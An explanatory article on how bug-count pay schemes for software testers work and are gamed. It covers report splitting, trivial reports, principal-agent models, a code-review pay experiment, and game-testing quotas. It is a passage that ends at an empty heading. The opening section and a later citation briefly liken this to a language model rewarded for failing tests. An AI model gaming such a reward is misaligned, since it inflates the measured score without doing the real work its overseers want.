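# Bug-count incentives for software testers and developers, and how they were gamed

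## Bug-count pay schemes and what they count

A bug-count incentive is pay, a bonus, a rank or a review score that depends on a number of bugs, which are faults in a program that someone wants corrected. Software companies have applied such incentives to testers, who look for bugs, and to developers, who write and repair the program. They reason that better testers find more bugs and better developers make fewer. In *Software Engineering Metrics* (2004), Cem Kaner, a former test manager, and Walter Bond report that they knew of companies that awarded testers bonuses based on bug counts or gave the counts heavy weight in promotions and raises.

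Practitioners have objected since at least the 1990s that people can change the bug count without improving the program. Researchers create a similar incentive when they train a language model to write tests for code and reward it whenever a test makes the code fail.

### From discovery to resolution

These schemes usually count bug reports, which are records in a tracking system that each describe one bug. *Painless Bug Tracking* (2000), an essay by the programmer Joel Spolsky, gives an invented example. A tester named Jill is uploading files when the server crashes. She restarts everything, repeats her steps on a clean machine and gets the same crash. By experiment, she cuts the list of about twenty steps in her notes to four that always cause the crash, then files a report. This adds one report to her count, as it would have if she had not repeated the crash or shortened the list.

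Spolsky prints the full bug record, which includes a title, the area of the program, the version, the computer Jill used, a priority ("must fix") and a dated history. Jill opened the report on 1 November 2000 and assigned it to the lead developer. He resolved it the next day as "won't fix", Jill reactivated it the same day, and on 3 November it went to another programmer. It was eventually fixed and closed. A manager counting accepted reports would have scored this one as a failure while it was marked "won't fix" and as a success after the repair.

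Larger projects move bug reports through formal stages. Bugzilla, the tracking system that the Mozilla and WebKit browser projects use, gives each report a status and, once someone has dealt with it, a resolution. According to its help page, *A Bug's Life Cycle*, a report can start as "unconfirmed" and becomes "new" when someone with the right permission confirms it. According to WebKit's *Bug Life Cycle*, the reviewer at this stage may immediately resolve the report as a duplicate if it has the same cause as an earlier one, as "works for me" if the latest code no longer seems to have the bug, or as invalid. Otherwise a developer takes it on and resolves it. Under Mozilla's rules, the quality assurance staff then verify that resolution or reopen the report.

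"Fixed" is only one of the possible resolutions. Microsoft's *Won't Fix or Postponed?* explains several others:

- "By design" means that the program behaves as its makers intended.
- "Not repro" means that the reporter was mistaken and the bug does not exist.
- "Postponed" means that the bug is real and the team will reconsider it for the next version.
- "Won't fix" means that the bug is real and the team will leave it alone in the next version too.

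The boundaries between these categories can be unclear. *Resolving Resolutions*, another Microsoft blog post, says that a developer who wants to close a report as "not repro" should first run the exact steps on the same configuration and build. If the failure appears there but not in the current build, someone has fixed it since, perhaps by accident. Microsoft's *Bug counts as key performance indicators (KPI) for testers* objects to managers tracking fix rates because a tester has still found a real bug even if the team postpones it or declines to fix it.

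Severity measures how much harm a bug does, from lost data down to a misspelled word, while priority ranks how soon the team wants it fixed. A misspelled company name on the opening screen does little harm but may still be fixed first. In *Larry's rules of software engineering #2*, Microsoft developer Larry Osterman passes on a colleague's warning that the tester often sets the severity, which leaves room for abuse unless somebody else reviews every report.

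A manager can measure something at each stage from filing to release. Filed reports can be counted per tester, per week or per area of the program, and also per developer, since each fault is in somebody's code. Review gives the share of duplicates and invalid reports, resolution gives the fix rate, and verification gives the number of reopened reports. After release, the manager can eventually count the bugs that customers find and the testers missed. Each number after filing depends on somebody's judgment, and Kaner and Bond point out that different people will sometimes judge the same report differently. None of the numbers before release includes suppressed reports, which are bugs that someone knows about but keeps out of the tracking system.

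### Why managers turned to the count

Osterman gives his best guess at the reasoning as an imagined conversation between two test managers. They want something concrete for their testers' performance reviews, and they agree that the best testers file the most bugs. They then realize that testers could file dozens of bogus ones, so they decide to count only the reports that end as "fixed". This explains the appeal, since the tracking system already holds the figure and the filter seems to prevent cheating.

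The Microsoft post on performance indicators describes managers who build spreadsheets with formulas based on the number of bug reports, fix rates and severity. Its author suspects they do this because bug numbers are easy to collect, or because they believe testing exists simply to find bugs. Kaner's consulting clients had a more sympathetic reason. When he objected, they replied that they had to measure their staff somehow. His own method was to read the testers' bug reports and talk to the people they worked with, which takes far longer than comparing numbers in a spreadsheet.

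Managers can use the count in a review as a plain total, a weekly or monthly rate, or a quota. Alan Page later wrote on a Microsoft blog that he had to find ten bugs a week when he started at the company. Managers can also weight the total by severity, which requires someone to choose the weights and grade each bug. Osterman compares a tester who finds four buffer overflows in two weeks with one who finds twenty trivial bugs. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, are often security holes. A plain count puts the second tester ahead five to one, and the first comes out ahead only if each overflow counts for more than five trivial bugs.

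### The textbook measures

Books on software measurement gave the count some authority. Kaner cites two of them in *Don't Use Bug Counts to Measure Testers*, a column in STQE Magazine (1999). Robert Grady and Deborah Caswell's *Software Metrics* has "average reported defects per working day". Norman Fenton and Shari Lawrence Pfleeger's book of the same main title has "tester efficiency", the number of faults found per thousand lines of code (KLOC). As formulas:

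- reported defects per working day = defects reported ÷ working days
- tester efficiency = faults found ÷ (lines of code ÷ 1,000)

A tester who reports 60 defects in 20 working days scores 3 defects per working day by Grady and Caswell's measure. If the tester found those defects in 30,000 lines of code, the score by Fenton and Pfleeger's measure is 2 defects per thousand lines. Both scores would fall if the tester did equally good work on a program with fewer defects.

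Kaner argued against comparing individual testers by these measures, even if the bug report is a tester's main product. He thought the counts measure individuals poorly and that using them has serious side effects. The textbooks give less support to the practice than their formulas suggest. *Performance Assessment Metrics for Software Testers* (Kanij, Merkel and Grundy, 2012) reports that Grady and Caswell described industrial use of their measure for improving the software process. Kaner lists Grady and Caswell among those who warn against measuring individuals, except privately and for the individual's own benefit.

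He backed his answer with two cases from his own projects. In the first, management was eager to ship an unreliable product, and he assigned a talented tester to look only for bugs serious enough to block the release. The tester reported as few as four bugs a month, while each of the other eleven reported perhaps 25 to 150. But in most weeks the tester found one of the bugs that delayed the release, often the only one, and the team kept the product off the market for six months past its planned date. In the second case, a senior tester spent five weeks checking a risky area and found about five bugs. His report that the area was sound helped the team ship a day early, and few complaints followed.

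Kaner and Bond add an argument about scales. Suppose four testers find 1, 51, 950 and 1,000 bugs. If equal differences in the count mean equal differences in quality, the tester with 1,000 is as far ahead of the one with 950 as the tester with 51 is ahead of the one with 1. Saying that a tester with twice the count is twice as good is a stronger claim still. If neither claim holds, the count can at most rank testers, and Kaner's example of the hunter casts doubt even on the ranking. A flat bonus per bug goes beyond ranking, because it pays the same amount for a tester's 1,000th bug as for the first.

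### Who gains and who loses from one more bug

Schemes differ in whether the count affects testers, developers or both. In the table, *a* is what a tester gains when one more bug is counted, *b* is what a developer loses by it, and *c* is what a developer gains if the scheme also rewards developers, for instance for fixing the bug. Each may be money or a change in ranking. The column for the pair adds the two payoffs, as if the tester and the developer pooled their gains and losses.

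| Scheme | Tester | Developer | The pair | Gaming it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tester gains | +*a* | 0 | +*a* | Report splitting (filing one problem as several reports); trivial reports |
| The developer loses | 0 | −*b* | −*b* | Suppressed reports; disputes over what is a bug |
| Both hold at once | +*a* | −*b* | *a* − *b* | Splitting on one side and disputes on the other; quiet deals to leave bugs out when *b* is larger than *a* |
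| Both gain | +*a* | +*c* | *a* + *c* | Collusion (an agreement to raise both rewards at the payer's expense), with bugs planted for the tester to find |
| The developer pays the tester | +*a* | −*a* | 0 | Splitting and trivial reports; a dispute over every report |

Where the pair's total is positive, the tester and developer can make money from the employer by producing one more bug. This is true even in the top row, although there the tester would have to share the bonus to interest the developer. Where the total is negative, both can be better off if the bug never reaches the tracking system. When the developer pays the tester, an extra bug only moves money from one to the other, so planting bugs together earns the pair nothing. They still quarrel over each report, and now the developer's own money depends on the outcome.

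The payoffs include only what the scheme pays. A developer whose payoff in the top row is zero still spends time on each repair, and the tester or the developer may also care about the product or about being known as honest.

### How far to trust the evidence

Much of what we know about how these schemes worked in practice comes from practitioners' articles. Page's is the most direct because he gives an unflattering account of his own conduct under a quota. Osterman writes as a developer who received the bug reports, and he wrote his dialogues to make a point. Kaner managed or worked on the projects he describes, so the judgment that the low scorers had done good work is also his. These accounts are good evidence that a given trick happens and of how it works, but we can learn little from them about how often it happens, or about companies where a count did no harm and nobody wrote about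 it.

Several of the critics also belonged to the same circle, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among strangers. In *Testing Testers*, a column about a meeting of the Software Test Managers Roundtable, the testing consultant James Bach called counting bug reports nearly meaningless. Kaner and Bond drew on two meetings of that roundtable, Kaner's interviews of test managers, and his consulting work. They name Bach as a participant in one of the roundtable's earlier sessions.

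Surveys cover a wider range of people, but they mostly record opinions. Kanij and colleagues received 104 responses, mostly from people who test other people's code, to a survey on five possible factors in judging a tester. Respondents rated the number of bugs found as significantly less important than each of the other four factors, which included the severity of the bugs and the quality of the reports. They came from online groups with an unknown response rate, and they were rating a measure that might one day be used to judge them. Managers were less dismissive of the count. *Performance Appraisal of Software Testers* (Kanij, Grundy and Merkel, 2014) reports a survey of 18 project managers, in which two proposed the number of bugs found as a criterion, one proposed severity, and four proposed the bugs found after delivery. The researchers could not tell whether the managers who favoured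 the count were unaware of its problems or had found them milder in practice than Kaner did. They also warned against generalizing from so few answers.

It is even harder to establish how common the schemes are. *A Survey of Software Engineering Practices in Turkey* (2014) found generally low use of a group of quality measures that included bugs found per day by each tester, but it did not cover pay. For *A laboratory experiment on using different financial-incentivization schemes in software-engineering experimentation* (2025), Bershadskyy and colleagues surveyed 30 practitioners, most of them in Germany and only two of them testers. None reported that their employer paid a bonus for the quality of their own work, such as a sum for each correctly identified bug. Twelve said they would prefer such a bonus.

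The same researchers ran one of the few controlled experiments. They gave 67 participants, recruited at a German university, a piece of Java code with three bugs in it and paid them in one of three ways:

- a fixed sum;
- a fixed sum plus a large bonus for finding every bug, less deductions for time spent and for each line marked as faulty;
- a fixed sum plus an amount that rose with the average number of bugs their group found.

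The researchers scored each person from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed bugs and false alarms. The fixed-pay group averaged 0.26 and the other two 0.16 and 0.15, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. These differences were not statistically significant, but with 22 or 23 people per group, only a very large effect could have reached significance. Pay did seem to affect how long people worked. People who lost money for each minute they took finished in about twelve and a half minutes on average, compared with more than twenty for those on the group bonus, a significant difference. Nobody earned a personal reward for each bug, and because each person completed a single review, they had no opportunity to split bug reports or bargain with developers.

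## Why pay tied to a bug count changes the work

A bug count is a surrogate measure, an easily counted quantity that stands in for how good a tester is. Using it does little harm while the count and the tester's skill rise and fall together. But tying pay to the count gives testers a reason to raise it in whatever way takes the least effort, and that may not be better testing.

### Construct validity

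A measure has construct validity if it measures the quality its users think it measures. Kaner and Bond illustrate the idea with a teacher who grades students by how close they sit to the lectern, from 100 for front and centre down to 0 for the far rear corner. The rule is objective, since two people with a tape measure would give the same grades, but where students sit has no systematic connection with how well they do in the course. Students who found out about the rule could also raise their grades without learning anything, by coming early and sitting at the front.

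Kaner and Bond therefore want a measurement rule to come from a model or theory, ideally one in which a change in the quality being measured causes a change in the number. They turn this into ten questions to ask about any metric. The table summarizes their answers for a bug count that a company uses to judge testers.

| Question | Answer for the bug count |
|---|---|
| What is the purpose? | To evaluate staff, so the stakes are high |
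| What is the scope? | One project or many; a wider scope lets in more outside influences |
| What attribute do we want to measure? | The tester's quality, which has many parts |
| What is the attribute's natural scale? | Unknown |
| How much does the attribute vary? | Unknown, but all human performance varies |
| What are the metric and the instrument? | A count, perhaps per week or weighted by severity |
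| What is the metric's natural scale? | A ranking at most, unless equal gaps in the count mean equal gaps in quality |
| How much do readings vary? | People disagree about duplicates, user errors and what is too minor to count |
| How does the attribute relate to the metric? | No model connects them; the count is a surrogate |
| What side effects can we foresee? | More reports, and less of the work that produces none |

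A tester's quality covers much more than the number of bugs they report. Kaner and Bond break it down into skill, effectiveness, efficiency, productivity, diligence, courage and credibility, and a tester can do well on some of these and poorly on others. Someone who tests a bug-free part of the program may work efficiently and file no bugs. Testers also build tools, write documentation and coach customer support staff, and some contribute entirely by helping other people find bugs. The count can also change for reasons unrelated to the tester. A manager can make one tester look brilliant by assigning an area full of bugs, or build a case for firing another by assigning stable code.

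Kaner and Bond accept some uses of bug counts. Programmers can privately count their own mistakes to find patterns, and a rough measure may be good enough for coaching among friends. But they ask for stronger validation as the stakes rise, and the stakes are considerably higher when the count affects pay.

They expect a tester under a bug-count incentive to spend limited time on quick, superficial tests rather than slow ones that might expose a serious fault. They also expect the tester to do less coaching, write less documentation and research each bug less before filing it.

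### A model of pay when only some work counts

In economics, a principal pays an agent to do work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied agents who have several tasks, not all of which the principal can measure. One of their examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics of that policy feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

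Applied to a tester, the model has two kinds of effort. Counted effort, *t*₁, produces bug reports quickly. Uncounted effort, *t*₂, goes into coaching, documentation and difficult investigations that may yield nothing. The tester's pay is

*w* = *a* + *b* · *n*

where *a* is a fixed salary, *b* is the payment per report and *n* is the number of reports. (These letters are separate from those in the earlier table of payoffs.) The count equals *t*₁ plus a random error with variance σ², because luck and the assigned area affect it too. The firm's benefit is *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂), the effort costs the tester *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂), and *r* measures how much the tester dislikes uncertain pay.

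The tester adds counted effort until one more unit costs as much as it pays, so *C*₁ = *b*, where the subscript means the effect of one more unit of *t*₁. Uncounted effort earns nothing extra, so the tester stops when more of it would become a burden, at *C*₂ = 0. The firm anticipates both choices and sets *b* to maximize the combined gain of the two parties:

*B* − *C* − ½ *r* *b*² σ²

The last term is the cost of making the tester bear risk. The salary drops out because it only divides the gain between them. The best payment per report is then

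*b* = (*B*₁ − *k* *B*₂) ÷ (1 + *r* σ² *D*)

For each additional unit of counted effort, the tester gives up *k* = *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂ units of uncounted effort. *C*₁₂ is how much harder one kind of work becomes when the tester does more of the other, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly uncounted work becomes harder as the tester does more of it. *D* = *C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂² / *C*₂₂ is how quickly counted work becomes harder once the tester has adjusted the amount of uncounted work. When *D* is large, pay changes behaviour only slightly.

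The top of the fraction is the value of one more unit of counted work minus the value of the work it displaces, so it shrinks as uncounted work becomes more valuable or easier to neglect. The bottom grows when the count is noisier or the tester dislikes risk more. Either change makes the best *b* smaller.

If the displaced work is worth more than the counted work, the optimal *b* is negative, so testers would be charged for each report. They could avoid the charge by not filing, so the best practical value is zero. This holds even if σ² is zero and the count is perfectly accurate, so better record-keeping does not remove the problem.

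The best *b* can also be large when *C*₁₂ is negative, meaning that each kind of work makes the other easier. This may happen because hunting for quick bugs teaches a tester how the program works. Paying for reports then encourages the uncounted work as well.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give special attention to the case in which the burden on the agent depends only on total effort, however it is divided among tasks. Any positive *b* then makes counted work pay better than uncounted work, so the agent stops doing the uncounted work. A firm that wants some of each has to set *b* to zero.

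They prove a version of this for a home contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing if the contractor neglects courtesy and detail entirely. If the contract rewards timeliness, the contractor neglects everything else, which makes the job worthless. If it penalizes timeliness, the contractor neglects the schedule and puts in no more total effort than before. Under a fixed price, the contractor does not care how the effort is divided and follows the homeowner's wishes. The fixed price is therefore best, even for a contractor who does not mind risk.

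This proof fits testing imperfectly, because minor bug reports have some value on their own. It also assumes that people willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. A firm whose testers would do very little on salary might gain from paying per report, because poorly directed work can be better than none.

The paper also cites evidence on how firms pay people. In the electronics industry, Anderson and Schmittlein found that difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm used its own sales staff instead of independent representatives. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned stores typically receive no explicit incentives. Both patterns are consistent with the model, but neither concerns software or shows what happens to the quality of work when a firm changes its pay scheme.

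Another result is that the firm should, where possible, give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. A software company could pay per report only for a narrow job, such as checking screens for misspellings, and have salaried testers do the investigations.

In the model so far, the tester does two kinds of real work. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) uses a variant in which one kind of effort is "window dressing", which raises the measured result but adds no value. Report splitting is an example, since it raises the count but gives developers nothing new to fix. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 passed students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. They note that if manipulation wastes resources, the best incentive balances that waste against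 the real work the incentive encourages. This is a reason to lower *b* even when the tester neglects no other work. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the multitask result to AI systems, whose designers can put only some parts of a task into a reward function.

### An invented example

Suppose a trivial bug takes one hour to find and report and is worth 1 unit to the firm, while a release-blocking bug takes 20 hours and is worth 100 units. The firm pays $10 for each report on top of a salary. A tester with 40 hours could spend them in either of these ways:

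| | Trivial bugs only | Release-blocking bugs only |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 40 | 2 |
| Bonus | $400 | $20 |
| Value to the firm | 40 units | 200 units |

A tester earns $10 an hour finding trivial bugs and 50 cents an hour finding blocking bugs, though an hour of the first is worth 1 unit to the firm and an hour of the second is worth 5. The tester therefore earns twenty times as much for work worth a fifth as much to the firm. Kaner's tester who filed as few as four bugs a month was doing the kind of work that finds blocking bugs.

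If we ignore the 50 cents and treat the search for blocking bugs as uncounted, we can put these numbers into the top of the fraction. In a fixed 40-hour week, each hour on trivial bugs takes a full hour from the search for serious ones, so *k* is 1, the result is 1 − 5 = −4, and the best payment is zero. If the bonus persuaded the tester to work longer, *k* could be lower, but a positive payment would make sense only if *k* fell below 0.2. Each additional hour on trivial bugs would then take less than 12 minutes from the search for serious ones.

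The tester also faces more risk than the table shows, because 20 hours of searching may turn up nothing. The firm should still prefer the search whenever its chance of success is better than one in five, since the same 20 hours would otherwise yield trivial bugs worth 20 units in total. A tester who cares only about the bonus would never prefer the search, because even certain success pays $10, against $200 for the trivial bugs.

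The firm could change the prices. At $200 for a blocking bug the two plans pay the same, and above that the search pays better. The firm would then depend on somebody to decide which bugs are blocking, and each decision would change the tester's pay by $190.

### Distortion, dysfunction and partial supervision

Kaner and Bond take two definitions from the management researcher Robert Austin. A measurement system creates distortion if it gives employees an incentive to spend their time making the numbers look better instead of pursuing the organization's goals. It is dysfunctional if the distortion is so great that employees provide less value than they would with no measurement. If the tester in the example would have found two blocking bugs on a plain salary, the bonus is dysfunctional. If the tester would have done 30 units' worth of work on that salary, the bonus has distorted the work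 but the firm is still better off.

In *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (1996), Austin distinguishes three ways of supervising an employee. Under full supervision, the manager measures every kind of effort that matters. With no supervision, the manager relies on the employee's own wish to do good work. Under partial supervision, the manager measures and rewards only some of the kinds of effort that matter. Austin argues that partial supervision is likely to cause dysfunction, because employees move effort from what the manager doesn't measure to what the manager rewards. Full supervision would prevent this, but it is usually too expensive for work as complicated as software development, so a firm that ties pay to measurements is likely to end up with partial supervision.

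He also argues that the early results can mislead the manager. To illustrate this with the same invented prices, suppose a salaried tester takes some pride in finding serious bugs and gives them up only when the bonus becomes large:

| Bonus | Hours on trivial bugs | Hours on a blocking bug | Reports | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 11 | 110 units |
| Small | 16 | 20 | 17 | 116 units |
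| Large | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 units |

The small bonus works as intended, because the tester puts in six more hours and neglects nothing. The large one more than doubles the number of reports but cuts the value by about two thirds. A manager who looks only at the number of reports would see an improvement both times and might raise the bonus again.

Austin's argument is mainly theoretical, supported by examples from organizations. It depends on the manager having no other information. A manager who reads the reports and talks to the developers, as Kaner did, can notice that the serious bugs have disappeared.

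### Programmers with different goals

Experiments offer more direct evidence that software developers shift their effort towards a stated goal. Kaner and Bond cite Gerald Weinberg and Edward Schulman's *Goals and Performance in Computer Programming* (1974) for the point that people are good at adapting to whatever others measure. Weinberg and Schulman gave five teams the same program to write and asked each team to put a different goal first. They then ranked all five teams on all five goals, with 1 as the best:

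| The team's own goal | Least memory | Most readable output | Most readable code | Least code | Least programming time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least memory | **1** | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Most readable output | 5 | **1** | 1 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Most readable code | 3 | 2 | **2** | 3 | 4 |
| Least code | 2 | 5 | 3 | **1** | 2–3 |
| Least programming time | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | **1** |

Four of the five teams came first on their own goal. The fifth, which aimed for readable code, came second to the team that aimed for readable output. These gains came with worse results on other measures. The team that finished fastest wrote the least readable code, and the team that used the least memory took the longest. The team with the most readable output used the most memory and wrote the most code.

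Luck is an unlikely explanation for these rankings. Each goal had only one team, so some teams might have happened to be good at the goal they were given. But of the 120 ways to match five teams with five goals, only two would line up with the rankings as closely as the actual assignment did. The goals did not all conflict, since one team came first on both kinds of readability. In terms of the model, effort towards one goal can help with another.

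*The impact of goals on software project management* describes a similar effect on planning decisions. One group had cost and schedule goals, and the other had quality and schedule goals. The cost group made smaller cost adjustments, was more willing to let the project run late, and had lower costs than the quality group. The quality group hired more staff in the later stages, assigned a larger share of them to quality assurance, and achieved higher quality.

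Both experiments varied people's goals, not their pay per unit of output. They support the claim that people direct their effort toward the target they are given, but they cannot show how strongly paying testers per bug would draw them away from other work.

### An experiment on paying code reviewers

Bershadskyy and colleagues did vary the pay in their code-review experiment, and they used their survey of 30 practitioners to choose realistic schemes. People could select several components of pay:

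| Component of pay | In use | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Wage for time worked | 24 | 16 |
| Fixed payment per task | 2 | 0 |
| Bonus linked to company performance | 12 | 16 |
| Bonus for the quality of one's own work, such as a sum per correctly identified bug | 0 | 12 |
| Bonus for working fast | 0 | 9 |
| Bonus for completing a task, such as finding all the bugs | 0 | 3 |
| Penalty for low quality or slow work | 0 | 0 |

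The most common arrangement was a fixed wage alone, which 15 respondents had. Seven preferred a wage plus a company bonus, the most popular choice, and six preferred a wage alone. Five of the seven also gave their preferred split, which averaged 83% wage and 17% bonus. The researchers recruited respondents through personal contacts, social media and one company, so the figures do not represent the industry.

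The people who wanted a bonus for their own work combined it with other pay components in many different ways, and no combination that included it ranked first. The researchers therefore built their experiment around the wage with a company bonus.

They created the three bugs in the experiment by making small changes to a working program for sorting and searching. The participants, mostly students, ticked each line that they thought was wrong and could submit whenever they liked. They knew that the program misbehaved but not how many bugs it had. Bershadskyy and colleagues used these payment rules:

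- **Fixed pay:** €30.
- **Group bonus:** €25, plus €2.50 times the average number of bugs that the group found.
- **All-or-nothing bonus:** €20, plus €30 for finding all three bugs, minus €0.20 per minute and €1 per line marked.

The researchers derived the second rule from the survey. They modeled the third on unpaid open-source developers, who care mostly about making the program work and could spend their time on something else.

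The main outcome was the F1 score, which equals 2*TP* ÷ (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*). *TP* is the number of bugs found, *FP* the number of correct lines marked as faulty and *FN* the number of bugs missed. Someone who finds one bug, misses two and wrongly marks two lines scores 2 ÷ (2 + 2 + 2), or about 0.33.

| Condition | Participants | Average F1 | Average time | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | 22 | 0.26 | 16 min 22 s | €30.00 |
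| All-or-nothing bonus | 22 | 0.16 | 12 min 25 s | €14.61 |
| Group bonus | 23 | 0.15 | 20 min 39 s | €26.74 |

The researchers predicted that reviewers on fixed pay would do worst. Their tests of this prediction gave p-values of 0.896 and 0.923, which are so high partly because reviewers on fixed pay had higher F1 scores than those offered bonuses. Tests in the opposite direction would have given roughly 0.10 and 0.08, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. The F1 results are therefore weak evidence that bonuses make reviewers worse, and no evidence that bonuses make them better.

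The effect on time is clearer. The two bonus groups differed significantly (p = 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons), although neither differed significantly from the fixed-pay group. People whose pay fell with every minute hurried and missed bugs, finding an average of 0.59 of the three. Bershadskyy and colleagues connect this to Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. In an exploratory analysis, each additional minute was associated with an F1 score about 0.016 higher. When the researchers controlled for time, the gap between the all-or-nothing group and the fixed-pay group shrank from 0.144 to 0.054.

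The all-or-nothing rule also gave people good reason to give up, because finding one or two bugs earned nothing. A participant who spent 12 minutes and marked three lines lost about €5.40 in charges, so trying was worthwhile only with at least an 18% chance of finding all three bugs. Two of the 67 participants found all three. The average participant in this group earned less than the €20 they would have received for submitting immediately with no lines marked.

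The group bonus was weak for a different reason. In a group of ten, one more bug would raise the average by 0.1 and the finder's pay by 25 cents. Yet people on this bonus worked the longest. The researchers suggest social pressure was responsible, which fits their finding that these people tended to report more engagement, distress and worry.

No condition in the experiment paid people for each bug they themselves found, so the results do not show whether such a payment leads reviewers to find more bugs, or whether they would neglect serious bugs for trivial ones. To test this, researchers would need to compare a fixed wage with a payment per accepted report, on a program that contains trivial bugs that are quick to find and serious ones that take longer. They would also need to let participants decide how many reports to file for each problem, and score the results by both the number and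 value of the bugs.

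## Paying testers by the bugs they report

A tester paid for each bug report can file more reports without finding more problems. The tester decides whether to report two faults together or separately, how serious they are, and whether to report a doubtful case. Most of the evidence on how testers use that freedom comes from people who worked under such schemes or received the reports, and few of them measured anything.

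### One dialog box, two reports

Osterman's Microsoft post works through a small case. A program displays the prompt "Plsae enter you password:" next to a text field that does not line up with it. He expects most testers with no stake in the count to file one report, "Multiple errors in password dialog box", covering both the spelling and the alignment. They might also file a localization report, about adapting the program to other languages, because the gap between the prompt and the field is too small. That one is separate because it belongs to a different category of bug. A tester whose performance review depends on the count also separates the spelling from the alignment. Leaving out the localization report, and with invented titles for the split reports, the tracking system would show this:

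| Tester | Reports | Resolution | Bugs counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake in the count | "Multiple errors in password dialog box" | Fixed | 1 |
| Reviewed by the count | "Password prompt misspelled"; "Password field misaligned" | Both fixed | 2 |

Both split reports are accurate, and a developer who repairs the dialog will close both as fixed. The prompt has a second mistake, "you" for "your", which a tester could file as a third report. Osterman considers this case a nit, since resolving two such reports takes him little more work than resolving one. But an employer who pays per bug pays twice for one discovery, and to a manager who compares totals, the tester looks twice as productive.

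The choice of unit matters more when the same weakness appears all over a program. In DevelopSense's *Best Bug… or Bugs?*, the testing consultant Michael Bolton describes trying out OpenEMR, an open-source program for medical records, at a 2009 conference. He saw more than a dozen cases of careless input checking, and practically every input field had a problem. He could have filed hundreds of reports, but he stopped noting individual fields and filed a single report about the pattern. He admits that he would find the easy extra reports hard to resist if someone judged him by his bug count.

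Bolton's reason for stopping was that each report takes time away from testing something else, such as the integrity of the database. He had also managed a product programmed by an outside company, and found that each additional report of the same kind was worth less than the last. Once his team saw a pattern, it would stop looking, send the product back, and require the outside programmers to check all of it for that kind of fault.

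Separate reports can still be useful, because a developer who closes one general report may have missed a field, and a list of fields would show which ones remain to be fixed. Splitting a report is not always dishonest, and a manager cannot tell from the records alone whether a tester did it to help the developer or to earn more.

Dorans (2018), in *QA - Defect Count is Defunct*, describes the same habit among video game testers. Under a weekly quota, they split a catch-all report into one report for each symptom. They also compete to file the same bugs first, and they stop working together because they cannot share credit for a bug.

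### Trivial bugs, near-duplicates and design quibbles

Kaner predicted in his STQE Magazine column that testers asked for more bugs would supply them, but that the extra ones might be minor, similar to bugs already on file, or quibbles about the design. These invented entries show how each might appear in a tracking system, along with two other ways to raise a score:

| Way to raise the score | What the record shows | Likely resolution |
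|---|---|---|
| Trivial bug | "Extra space in the licence text" | Fixed, because it takes a minute |
| Near-duplicate | "Crash when uploading a PNG file", a day after "Crash when uploading a JPEG file" | Duplicate, if someone notices the common cause |
| Design quibble | "Cancel button should be on the left" | By design, perhaps after an argument |
| Inflated severity | A misaligned label with the grade "major" | Fixed, often with the grade unchanged |
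| Preference for buggy areas | Forty reports on a new screen, none on the payment code | Mostly fixed |

Near-duplicates are hard to police because testers see a bug's symptoms but not its cause. The two upload crashes might come from one faulty routine or from two, and until a developer has read the code, a tester can honestly file both.

Bolton (2009), in *Issues about Metrics about Bugs*, defines a bug as anything that threatens the value of the product, so calling something a bug is a judgment about the relationship between a person and the product. A crash or a wrong calculation is an easy case, but a program that rejects a number as too big when a reasonable user would disagree is harder. The specification may set that limit, but an analyst may have misunderstood the users or mistyped the figure. Bolton wants testers to report such cases and leave the decision to the product owner.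 A manager who penalizes every report that ends as "by design" would discourage these useful questions along with quibbles about design.

The extra reports also affect how developers treat honest ones. Kaner points out that programmers who know about the incentive start to wonder whether the tester believes in the bug or is only raising the count. Osterman adds that testers become combative when a developer resolves their reports as anything but "fixed".

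### Quotas in game testing

The most detailed recent accounts come from the video game industry. According to TechSpot, testers there seem more valuable to the company when they find more bugs. PC Gamer's *Major game studios believed this company was providing experienced, well-staffed QA teams* draws on anonymous interviews with two current and eight former workers at Quantic Lab, a Romanian company that tests games for other studios. Workers familiar with the testing of *Cyberpunk 2077* said that Quantic's management set daily quotas and that testers met them by filing many low-impact reports. The game's developers received numerous reports of minor graphical glitches, while testers gave less attention to serious bugs, such as those that stopped players from progressing through the main story. Some of these serious bugs remained in the released game.

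Critics of the count would predict this, but the quota was only one of several problems. One worker estimated that only 10 of the first 30 people on the project had any testing experience, and that none of those 10 had more than a year. The pandemic also disrupted the work, and other teams were testing the same game. Quantic did not respond to PC Gamer in time for publication. The workers also alleged that testers were encouraged to log bugs through the accounts of people who were ill or had left, to make the team look larger to clients. Where this happens, even an accurate count of the reports under a person's name is a poor measure of that person's work.

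In December 2022, testers at Activision's offices in Texas and Minnesota publicly objected to bug quotas in a letter. According to *QA workers at Activision Blizzard call for an end to bug quotas* (Carter, 2022), the company enforced the quotas through performance improvement plans, which set targets for employees it considers underperforming. The workers asked the company to end the quotas and to commit to using the plans to help people improve, not as grounds for sudden dismissal. As TheGamer explains, an excellent tester could miss the quota on a nearly flawless game, while a poor tester could meet it on badly written code. The letter is good evidence that a large company was still using bug quotas in 2022, but it was part of a labour dispute. It describes harm to employees and gives no examples of padded reports. Activision had not responded when Carter wrote.

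A fixed quota also becomes harder to meet as a project nears its end. Dorans notes that targets tend not to fall as launch approaches, although a game in good shape should have fewer bugs left to find. Testers therefore have the strongest incentive to file trivial reports just before launch, when developers have the least time to read them.

### Severity grades and buggy areas

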